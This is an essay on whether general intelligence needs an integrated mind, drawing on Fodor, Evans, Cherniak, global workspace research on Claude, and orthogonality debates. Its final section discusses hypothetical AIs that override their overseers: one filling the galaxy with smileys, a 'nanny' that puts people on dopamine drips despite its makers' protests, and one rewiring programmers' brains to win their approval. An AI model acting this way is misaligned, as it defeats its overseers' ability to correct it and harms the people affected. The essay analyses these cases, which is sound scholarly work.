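# Does general intelligence require an integrated mind, and does that limit which AI minds are possible?

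## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and AI companies are trying to build machines that have even more. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a mind with that ability has to be like inside. Some hold that it must be integrated, which means that what it learns or represents in one domain is available and used in the others. Others hold that almost any mixture of abilities, beliefs and goals can exist in some mind. Still others take a position in between, that these are linked, but only loosely.

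Could an AI design bridges, turbines and microchips better than any human firm without understanding people? It would be unable to tell a joke from an insult or guess what a frightened person will do next. One reason to doubt that such an AI is possible is that engineering depends on how people behave. Crowds load a footbridge by walking on it, tired operators reach for the wrong switch, and clients ask for one thing while wanting another. An engineer with no model of this behavior would design some footbridges and control panels badly. McCarthy had a similar idea in his draft *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), where he expected that general intelligence would require models of actors with goals. On the other hand, stress in steel beams and social embarrassment look like separate subjects, and it is hard to see what would stop a builder from giving an AI knowledge of one without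 the other.

### Ability, knowledge and values

The engineer is a test of the *ability claim*, the claim that a generally intelligent mind cannot be very weak in any important domain. If the engineer is possible and counts as generally intelligent, the claim is false. Everyone agrees that minds can be somewhat lopsided, that is, far stronger in some domains than in others. Most people, for example, learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus. The dispute is over how lopsided a mind can be.

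It also matters whether "weak" means ignorant or unable to learn. An engineer that has never met a person, but would understand people tolerably well after a month among them, is only ignorant. An engineer that could spend a century among people and learn nothing about them is a far better counterexample, because its defect is much deeper.

The engineer might instead be good with people, and at everything else anyone tests, but believe that copper does not conduct electricity. The *knowledge claim* is that a generally intelligent mind cannot keep a gap or a false belief sealed off from the rest of what it knows. The copper belief would soon conflict with what the engineer knows about motors, household wiring and every circuit board it has ever designed. The engineer would then have to drop the belief, let the error spread, or keep inventing exceptions to protect the belief. But a mind could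 forever hold a false belief about the middle name of a minor eighteenth-century bishop, because hardly anything else depends on it. So the knowledge claim is most plausible for beliefs with many connections to others, and nobody should defend it for all beliefs alike.

Suppose the engineer is repaired again, so that it has no significant false beliefs. It knows what drowning is like for the person who drowns. Its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to get as much steel as possible into bridges, whether or not they stay up. According to the *value claim*, a generally intelligent mind's knowledge limits which goals it can keep, so an engineer that really understood drowning and the point of bridges could not go on wanting only steel. Opponents reply that this understanding would just make it better at getting steel into bridges.

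A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, someone could consistently think that an AI would have to understand people to be a superb engineer but might still not care about them.

### Integration and coherence

"Integrated" and "coherent" sound like near synonyms, and arguments in this area often shift from one to the other. Coherence is consistency among a mind's beliefs, preferences and actions. A mind is integrated if it can use what it has in one domain, such as knowledge or a skill, in another.

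A household machine could contain a chess program and a cooking program that share only a case. The chess program holds only facts about chess and the cooking program only facts about food, so they never contradict each other. This makes the machine coherent in a trivial sense, but it is not integrated. If the cooking program learns that it tends to underestimate how long things take, the chess program can't use that lesson and will keep losing games by running out of time.

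The opposite case is a delivery planner whose parts all consult a single store of facts. One entry gives the clearance under a certain bridge as 4.2 metres, and another gives it as 4.5. The planner is thoroughly integrated but contradicts itself. Integration makes this worse, because the contradiction affects the route planning, the loading and the insurance estimates all at once. A mind that connects everything has more chances to notice a conflict, but it may still fail to notice or fix it.

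Preferences can conflict, as beliefs can, and the standard way to show what is wrong with conflicting preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that takes an agent's money and gives her nothing in return. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a candidate considering three contracts for a professorship. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, and uses similar money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

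The candidate might protect herself by looking ahead, seeing where the trades lead, and refusing the first one. Some decades ago, philosophers answered this defence with a money pump that works even on agents who use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and then reasoning back to the present one. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, regard that answer as shaky, because backward induction requires the agent to keep trusting her own future rationality even at points she could reach only by having acted irrationally. They offer a simpler pump, meant to work on an agent with foresight without so strong an assumption.

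Suppose that their money pump works. It shows that a mind with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but only by someone who, like the dean, makes the right offers in the right order. It does not show that such a mind is impossible, and the candidate still exists. She is also quite well integrated, since she uses what she knows about money and prestige in every comparison she makes, but her comparisons are inconsistent with one another. Getting from the money pump to a limit on which minds can exist requires a further premise, for instance that builders or competitors will eliminate agents that keep losing money.

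### What "requires" can mean

People can easily take that last step, from "costly" to "impossible", without noticing. "Requires" has at least four meanings, some stronger than others, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different ones.

In its emptiest form, the requirement is *true by definition*. If "generally intelligent" means "good at everything", then a generally intelligent mind must be good at understanding people. The ability claim is then only about what a word means. It implies that we must not call the engineer generally intelligent, but leaves open whether anyone can build it. The definition also probably fits nothing, because there are codes that, as far as anyone knows, no physical machine could break in the lifetime of the universe, and a mind that can't break them is not good at everything.

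Better definitions ask for less. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk by a roboticist at Imperial College London and DeepMind, defines intelligence as the ability "to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments", and puts the weight on coping with environments that the agent has never seen. A wide variety is not all of them. A mind could meet this definition with a hole in it somewhere, and whether the hole can be large, and in a domain that matters, becomes a real question. (The word "important" in the ability claim needs watching for the same reason. Anyone who counts as important only those domains that every general mind handles well has made the claim true by definition again.)

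A much stronger requirement is one *forced by logic or physics*, which no builder could avoid with any amount of time and money. Logic and physics can give different answers. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) observes that a mind with infinite computing resources could solve any problem by brute force, while real minds have limited resources and have to rely on heuristics, shortcuts that reach good enough answers. The unlimited mind would not need integration, because it could work out bridges and people each from scratch, without carrying lessons from one to the other. So an argument that general intelligence needs integration can hardly rely on logic alone. It has to start from some limit on time, memory or energy and show that sharing knowledge between domains is the only way to work within that limit.

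If sharing is merely the best way, then an integrated mind is easier to build but not the only kind possible. Suppose a company wants an AI that understands engineering but not people, and starts from a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The company would have to remove what the text teaches about people. Novels and letters are easy to remove, but accident reports explain failures partly by what the operators thought was happening, and textbooks address a reader whom the writer is trying not to confuse. Removing people from these texts would be possible but expensive, and would remove some of the engineering too. A programmer who writes a chess program by hand needs no extra work to leave people out. How much harder it is to build a mind without integration therefore depends on the method, and could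 change as methods do.

Last, integration may be *usual in practice*, meaning that the generally intelligent minds observed so far have it. Those minds are a narrow sample: Yampolskiy counts about 100 billion humans who have ever lived, but they all share roughly one body plan and one kind of brain, and he treats the differences between them as trivial compared with the full range of possible designs. Traits that always occur together in people may do so only because evolution happened to combine them. Shanahan makes the same point about consciousness. Awareness of the world, emotion and the capacity to suffer tend to occur together in humans, but he thinks an artificial system could have some and lack others.

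Claims of these different strengths need different evidence. One working example of the engineer would refute the view that logic or physics rules it out, but not the view that such engineers are rare or expensive. A thousand well-rounded minds in a row would support the view that integration is usual, but would do very little to show that it is unavoidable.

### The space of possible minds

The question concerns the whole *space of possible minds*, which is the set of all mind designs that could exist, whether or not anyone builds them. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Shanahan includes Earth's animals, any extraterrestrials, kinds of intelligence that could have evolved but never did, and every sort of AI that someone might build.

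Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, proposed a research programme for mapping that space. Researchers would first survey what different "behaving systems" can do, then explain the differences by the virtual machines at work in them. A virtual machine exists as a pattern of processing inside another machine, as a word processor exists inside a laptop. We can describe what information a word processor stores and how it uses it without mentioning the laptop's chips, and Sloman thought minds could be described in the same way.

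Sloman rejected a single line between things that have minds and things that don't, because he thought that many differences matter and that none of them is the boundary. He also rejected a smooth scale from thermostats to professors, because he thought the space of designs has many discontinuities, where one design has a capacity that another lacks. His later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), gives an example. A threat may trigger two responses in an insect at once, fight and flee, and the stronger one wins. A creature that plans needs special machinery to construct descriptions of actions it has not taken, compare them, and store the useful ones for later. Sloman places many intermediate designs between the two. The same paper uses sleepwalkers to show that a single yes-or-no question about consciousness can be inadequate. A sleepwalker who opens a door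 and goes downstairs seems conscious because she must have seen the door and the stairs, but she also seems unconscious because she is asleep.

In his draft, McCarthy recommends ascribing mental qualities such as beliefs and wants to a machine one at a time, instead of asking whether it has a mind. Doyle, in *The Foundations of Psychology*, proposes studying all possible minds, but warns that nobody may be able to say in advance what belongs in that class.

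On Sloman's picture, minds can differ in many ways, so the ability claim needs an argument. It would be almost trivially true if minds lay along one scale, because a mind further up would be better at everything. Yampolskiy quotes Ivan Havel, who gives every conceivable ability its own axis, so that each mind is a point in a space of very many dimensions. The engineer would lie far out along the axes for structures and circuits and close to zero on the axis for understanding people. Those who think that logic or physics rules out the engineer must show that this region is empty, while those who think only that integration takes fewer resources must show that the region takes more resources to reach.

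Sloman describes one lopsided mind, a mathematician without a body that only invents conjectures and looks for proofs. It gets excited when a proof is nearly complete and anxious when the proof begins to look flawed, but it might never see a colour or have a toothache. Sloman finds nothing inconsistent in the idea, but that is only a claim about logical possibility. It does not threaten the ability claim, because a mind that does only mathematics is not generally intelligent. To threaten that claim, the mathematician would have to do well in many other domains and still be hopeless in one that matters.

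Minds can also differ in their goals. The best-known position on this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal.

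## The argument that thinking must draw on everything a mind knows

The best-known philosophical argument for integration starts from how people settle what to believe. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) argued that perception and language run on modules, systems that each handle one kind of input and are informationally encapsulated, meaning they cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads, which point inward on one line and outward on the other. One line still looks longer even to someone who has just measured both, because the visual system can't use the measurement. Thinking is different, in Fodor's view, because anything a person knows can help decide what else she should believe.

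### Any fact may matter

Fodor called belief formation *isotropic*, meaning that any fact may bear on any other. Botany, for example, could in principle constrain astronomy. Archaeology has drawn on astronomy in a similar way. Archaeologists had long known that Norse sailors camped at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland, but not exactly when. In 2021 Margot Kuitems, Michael Dee and colleagues dated the camp using a burst of particles, probably from a solar storm, that hit the atmosphere in 993. The burst raised the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, so trees around the world each grew one unusually radioactive ring. The team found that ring in wood from the camp that had been cut with a metal blade, which the local people did not make. They counted 28 more rings between it and the bark, so the trees came down in 1021.

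The reasoning uses solar physics, atmospheric chemistry, botany and the history of tools. A mind might know all of this and never get the date if its historical reasoning could consult only historical facts. Its builder could not have prevented the failure by listing the subjects relevant to Vikings, because nobody would have listed solar storms before somebody saw the connection.

Fodor also called belief formation *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that people judge a belief by how well it fits with everything else they believe. An archaeologist could still insist that the camp dates from 1300 by supposing that a second burst hit the Earth in 1272 and left no trace in any other tree-ring record. No single observation refutes her, but to save one date she has to give up tree-ring dating, which archaeologists rely on for much else.

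The argument's weak point is that Fodor's evidence for both properties came mostly from science. Establishing the Norse date took a team of specialists, several laboratories and decades of earlier work. Science as a whole may let any fact bear on any other, while individual scientists do so rather badly. Fodor himself claimed only that there was "some (more or less a priori) reason" to believe that thought may be nonmodular in important respects. He also thought that cognitive science had made almost no progress in explaining thought, perhaps for that reason.

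If Fodor was right, no mind made entirely of encapsulated modules could think well. The engineer that knows nothing about people could still exist, because a mind can use everything it knows even if it knows very little. His argument therefore supports the knowledge claim much more than the ability claim.

### What it takes to have a thought

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a requirement for thinking about anything at all, which he called the *Generality Constraint*. A thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G". For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full can also think that the kettle is full. If she had to learn that thought from scratch, she would have only a reaction to hot kettles, not the idea of a kettle. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a hot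 prime number.

The constraint excludes a great deal. 100 things and 100 properties give 10,000 simple thoughts of the form "a is F". If a mind could have any selection of these thoughts, there would be 2^10,000 possible repertoires. Under the constraint, a repertoire that includes certain things and certain properties must include every pairing of them. The choice of things and properties therefore determines the repertoire, which leaves only about 2^200 possibilities.

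But the constraint applies only to the thoughts a mind can entertain. The engineer that believes copper does not conduct electricity satisfies it, since it can think that copper conducts and reject the thought. Evans also meant the constraint as a condition on what counts as thinking, so if a machine with 10,000 separately stored responses performed well, as it might, he could reply only that it does not have thoughts. A builder has a more practical reason to satisfy the constraint, because 200 reusable parts can replace 10,000 separate ones, and each new property makes 100 new thoughts possible.

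Donald Davidson's argument concerns content, or what makes a belief a belief about one thing and not another. His paper "Rational Animals" (1982) takes up Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat, loses it, and barks up the wrong tree. Does the dog believe that the cat went up that oak? Davidson thought that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many others, for instance that trees grow, that they need soil and water, and that they have leaves or needles. No one item is compulsory, but a creature with none of them has no belief about trees. (He denied that dogs have any beliefs, partly on this ground and partly because he thought that belief needs language.)

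Davidson's argument would rule out a mind with a single belief, and also a mind that is wrong about nearly everything in some subject. Suppose the engineer says that copper does not conduct, is not a metal, is bright green when polished, and grows on bushes. With enough errors like these, there is no longer any reason to say that the beliefs are about copper. The argument therefore limits how large a sealed-off error can be, but it allows small ones.

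Fodor himself rejected this kind of holism. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), he and Ernest Lepore objected that if a belief's content depends on all the believer's other beliefs, two people who disagree about anything can hardly share a belief about anything else. Davidson's claim is weaker because it requires only "many" other beliefs, but it leaves unclear how many are enough. One can also accept, as Fodor did, that any belief may be evidence for any other, but deny that beliefs get their content from one another.

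### Sharing by broadcast

None of this explains how a fact about solar storms might reach a question about Vikings. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, describes a mechanism for sharing information. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed its best-known brain version with Jean-Pierre Changeux, summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In their summary, the brain has many specialised processors for tasks such as vision, language and movement, each fast and largely closed to the others. From time to time the brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them. A driver who hears a siren can then say that she heard it, look for the ambulance in her mirror, and pull over.

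Experiments show two signs that information is entering the workspace. One is ignition, in which brain activity, about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, either jumps to a sustained, widespread state or dies away. The other is limited capacity, which is why people attending closely to one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

Limited capacity can fit Fodor's argument, because any fact can bear on any other as long as there is a possible route between them, even if the routes can't all be used at once. The theory explains less about how the right fact gets selected. Broadcasting a fact about solar storms would have helped any archaeologist, but something first had to bring solar storms to mind.

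### What researchers found inside Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a workspace of this sort inside the company's Claude language models (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They began by looking for what the model is ready to put into words. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates.

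The researchers made a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change to the stream h at position t alters the stream in the final layer, at that position and at every later position t′. It then takes the average over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. Combining J(ℓ) with the model's conversion from final states to word scores gives a direction in the stream for each token. Pushing the stream in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. The *J-space* is the set of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

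The researchers tested whether the model reasons with these contents by swapping them. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space along the way, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than direct swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the spider concept to work out the number of legs, rather than that the spider direction already contains a bit of "8".

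A better test of broadcasting is whether one swap works for many purposes. When the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) made the expected answer the model's top choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Country names worked best and number words worst. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a form their lens does not detect. The experiment supports sharing but falls well short of showing that all the model's information is available throughout it.

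In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it processed a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages. Knowledge of the language was guiding the model's writing by one route and its answers by another, and after the swap the two no longer matched.

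The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over various ranges of layers, and tested the model on fourteen tasks. Under the heaviest removal, the model scored near zero on questions like the spider one and did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation and summaries. It did almost as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions and at judging whether a text is positive or negative. Anthropic describes the result as a loss of higher-order cognitive functions, which is too broad. The model did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once, so some of what it lost was a place to keep intermediate results.

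Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, call the finding a landmark, but point out that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while Claude makes a single pass through its layers for each token. They also say that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated, and suggest an experiment to test for it. Analyses that Gurnee and colleagues added later found something like ignition. When the researchers blended the inputs for two country names, the early layers tracked the blend, but from a little over a third of the way up, the model settled sharply on one country or the other.

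The lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token name, and Gurnee and colleagues have no rule for predicting which tasks will need the J-space. They also did not find separate, encapsulated modules that the workspace connects. Every layer uses the residual stream by design, so information can bypass the J-space without being isolated from the rest of the model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's commentary in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download.

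Nobody trained Claude specifically to develop a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache think one emerged in training because it helps with flexible planning. If they are right, this is evidence that sharing information between parts of a system is an efficient way to get general ability. The evidence is weaker because Claude's design included a common channel from the start. A fairer test would use a network whose parts start unconnected and can stay that way.

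### Islands, modules and fragments

Animals seem to get by with much less sharing. Susan Hurley argued in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003) that an animal can have *islands of practical rationality*, meaning that it can act for reasons in one setting but be unable to carry the reasoning over to another. She discussed experiments by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson in which a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, then received the other dish while the one it chose went to another chimpanzee. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount and so got the smaller. When numerals they had already learned replaced the sweets, they pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. When the real sweets returned, they went back to pointing to the larger amount.

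If these chimpanzees act for reasons, then acting for reasons does not need the full generality that Evans required of thought. But this does little to weaken the idea that *general* intelligence needs integration. The chimpanzee loses sweets because a strategy it already has does not carry over to them, and a mind with many more separate areas in which it could reason would still do badly in situations outside those areas.

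Peter Carruthers objects to this argument in the case of humans. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), he argued for massive modularity, the view that modules do our reasoning and planning as well as our seeing. His main reason is that a process that had to search everything the mind knows would never finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that Fodor gave his modules, among them speed, a fixed neural architecture and "shallow" outputs. Carruthers's modules need not have all nine, and their encapsulation is weaker. Fodor's visual system can never use the measurement of the lines, whereas a Carruthers module may be able to use any fact, but only a few on each occasion.

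With that change, Carruthers and Fodor disagree less than they first seem to. A mind that can consult only a limited amount at a time can still use a fact about solar storms to answer a question about Vikings. Carruthers also relies on global broadcasting, and on people talking to themselves, to combine what different modules produce. He has a good case against the view that a mind consults everything it knows at once, but a much weaker one against the view that it can consult anything it knows.

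In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton, where he lived, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him on different occasions, and that no fragment contained all three. Once he put the three together, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast to southwest.

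Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have made this picture more exact. They describe a mind by an access table, which lists situations and the information available to the mind in each. Someone may be unable to name an English word that ends in "mt" but immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" is one. The information is available to her for the second question but not for the first. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether she knows it without specifying what she needs it for.

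Failing to connect the things one knows can have serious consequences. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak points out that for at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear patches in bacterial cultures, and that a clear patch means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that stops bacteria.

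So generally intelligent minds can have gaps between things they know, and the knowledge claim is false if it means that everything they know must always work together. It is more plausible if it means only that they must be able to close such gaps once they compare what they know. Lewis's beliefs changed as soon as he compared them, and the microbiologists' knowledge was available to anyone who made the connection. A mind that compared the three directions, saw the conflict and still could not correct any of them would be a much better counterexample. Researchers who implant false beliefs in language models are testing something close to that.

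### How many beliefs a machine can check

Cherniak (1983) objected that Quine's picture of the belief system idealises human memory. His 1986 book uses a calculation that applies to any physical mind to explain why minds don't check all their beliefs against one another. A simple and certain way to check for consistency is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the independent propositions in the beliefs, one per line. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. Two propositions need four lines, three need eight, and n need 2^n.

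Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for twenty billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe. A proton is about 10^−15 metres across and light travels 3 × 10^8 metres a second, so each line takes about 3.3 × 10^−24 seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds, which is enough time to check about 1.9 × 10^41 lines. The computer could just finish a table for 137 propositions, which has 1.7 × 10^41 lines, but not one for 138, which has twice as many.

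More recent values lower the limit slightly. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old and the proton is 1.7 × 10^−15 metres across, the computer can handle only 135 propositions. Faster hardware barely helps, because doubling the speed adds only one proposition. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. Even if each operation checked a line, they would be enough for only 398 propositions.

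The calculation applies to truth tables, and there are better methods. Programs called SAT solvers often settle problems with many thousands of propositions, because the problems people care about tend to have structure the programs can use. But no known method is fast in every case. For beliefs that combine "all" and "some" with relations, such as "everyone trusts somebody who trusts nobody", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide every case.

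A mind could compare its beliefs only in pairs. With 138 beliefs there are 9,453 pairs, which a laptop could check quickly. But this would have missed Lewis's mistake, since any two of his three beliefs about Princeton are consistent and only all three together are not. Comparing beliefs in threes would have caught the mistake, but it takes 428,536 checks and could still miss a conflict among four beliefs. Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs, and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all. Guaranteed coherence is therefore far too much to demand of a general mind. Integration is a smaller demand, because a mind can make a fact available without checking it against everything else.

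### How strong the requirement is

Evans's and Davidson's requirements are close to true by definition. They specify what counts as a thought, or as a belief about copper, so a builder who cares only about performance can accept both without changing what they build. Fodor's argument is about performance, so it can support more than a definition. But if it meant that a mind must weigh everything it knows each time it forms a belief, no physical mind with much knowledge could meet the requirement.

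It is more plausible that a mind must be able to use anything it knows in any task that turns out to need it, though neither logic nor physics requires even this. A mind could have ten departments that share nothing. To cope with unforeseen problems, each would need its own copy of nearly every fact, because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter to it. That would take about ten times the memory, which is wasteful but possible. Keeping the copies up to date is harder. If one department learned when the Norse camped in Newfoundland, it couldn't send the date to the other nine without ending their isolation, so each of them would have to work it out again.

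The remaining claim is therefore that integration is *the best way* to get general intelligence when memory and time are limited, as they are for every real mind. Humans and Claude both have some integration, which fits this claim but is weak evidence by itself, since they are only two kinds of mind and Claude learned from human writing.

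## The argument that high intelligence rules out foolish goals

So far the case for integration has covered only what a mind knows and can do, but a mind also has goals. If it can use anything it knows in any task, it can presumably also use that knowledge when deciding what to aim at. Some people infer that a very intelligent machine could not keep a foolish goal. This is a form of the value claim, and its simplest versions began as objections to particular stories about AI disasters.

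### Smiles and smileys

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building intelligent machines that love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. In a 2006 draft chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, suggested how this could go wrong if such a machine became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. If its recogniser classified a tiny smiley face as a smile, the machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized ones.

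Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the story contradictory because its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky to make clear whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that he meant a failure of friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person. A mind can tell two pictures apart using only the pictures, but to decide whether both count as smiles, it needs a rule that is not in either picture. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Magical Categories* with a story he admits may be a legend. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photos of forest. It passed their tests but failed the army's, because they had photographed the tanks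 on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect clouds. It was stupid only by comparison with what the researchers wanted. If they had wanted a cloud detector, a network that learned to find tanks from the same photos would have seemed just as stupid.

Labelled examples leave many possible rules open. A two-by-two black-and-white picture has four pixels, so there are 16 possible pictures. Each way of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible rule, which makes 2^16, or 65,536, rules. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 64 rules still fit every label but differ on the other six pictures. Yudkowsky's example uses pictures 256 pixels on a side, which gives 2^65,536 pictures and 2^(2^65,536) rules. A teacher can label only a tiny fraction of these pictures, so the learner has to favour some rules over others from the start.

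More intelligence would help an AI find out which rule its makers had in mind, but by then a different rule may already control its rewards. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody has a reason to tell it that they don't count.

Hibbard had already changed his proposal by the time of this exchange. He now wanted machines to keep relearning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could manufacture whatever it counted as agreement. He added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not help, because the AI could fix everyone's face in a permanent grin. Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not apply to that AI, because it recognizes smiles correctly and gets the smiles it wants.

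### The nanny and the dopamine drip

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore turned Hibbard's objection into a longer argument. His main example comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, which puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore calls this computer the Maverick Nanny.

In the stories, the nanny's programmers tell it that they never meant this and that a mistake in its design produced the plan, but it carries on. Loosemore thinks this makes sense only if the AI follows what he calls the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*, treating any conclusion it reaches as beyond correction. But a superintelligent nanny would know that abstract concepts have blurred edges, that new evidence can overturn old beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut a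 search short and might have found another answer by continuing. It would therefore be treating its conclusions as beyond correction while knowing that they could be wrong.

Loosemore then argues that if the nanny dismisses overwhelming evidence of error about the drip, it has probably dismissed such evidence since its "childhood", and that a machine like that would never have become superintelligent. This argument assumes an integrated mind, in which the same reasoning serves every domain and a serious fault in it would do damage everywhere.

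The argument works against a nanny that is mistaken, but one of the first readers to comment on the essay described a nanny that makes no mistake. In this reader's example, the programmers try to define benevolence and end up with a formula, B001. The nanny maximises B001, knows that its makers meant something else, and correctly judges that the drip scores highest. Loosemore answered that this only repeats the standard story, since his essay is about the gap between such a formula and what people ordinarily mean.

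But this nanny doesn't need to think it is infallible. A chess player who knows she often miscalculates will double-check a move that takes her opponent's queen, but she won't take it back just because he looks upset, since she isn't trying to please him. Likewise, a fallible nanny would check that the drips work. Its makers' protests are strong evidence of what they want, but they are evidence of a mistake only if the nanny's goal is to do what its makers want.

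Loosemore has a better case when the designers make the AI ask before it acts. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of its plans. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't check with them first. His objection holds if the AI has a rule to ask before acting, because rewiring them without permission would break that rule. But if its only goal is to make its programmers as satisfied as possible, rewiring them is an efficient way to achieve it.

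He blames the stories on an assumption about design. In what he calls *Canonical Logical AI*, symbols stand for definite things, goals are explicit statements, and a utility function scores every state of the world. A single bad definition can then make the whole system fail. In *Swarm Relaxation Intelligence*, many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and the goals are likewise spread across the whole system. A plan that everyone hates would violate thousands of constraints at once. He notes that nobody has built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote were all swarm systems. He predicts that a logical AI would notice the flaw in its own design and recommend a swarm design.

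Neural networks, including today's language models, resemble the swarm design more than the logical one, so Loosemore was right that the logical design was not the only one worth discussing. His contrast also gives a reason to expect that a single mistaken definition would cause fewer disasters in a swarm system. But the system's constraints have to include some concern for what people want, and the swarm design doesn't guarantee that. Loosemore's own example of the design is the human brain, and some people have wanted dreadful things.

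### Pinker and Mitchell

Steven Pinker gives a shorter version in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it absurd to suppose that an AI could work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet cause disaster through basic misunderstandings. In his view, interpreting what a speaker means in context and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, not separate features that engineers might forget to install.

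Pinker also insists, in the same discussion, that intelligence is separate from motivation, so he sees no reason for a clever AI to want power. By the same reasoning, cleverness doesn't give an AI a desire to obey. His argument counts against an AI that tries to follow instructions and misreads them, but everything he says about intelligence is consistent with an AI that reads them correctly and pursues something else.

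Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, relies more openly on integration. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, she discussed AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is asked to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to get rid of people. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent without common sense. Her paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021) supports this doubt by arguing that human intelligence appears to be a tightly integrated system, in which reasoning, emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense depend on one another, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests anyone could extract "pure rationality" from it.

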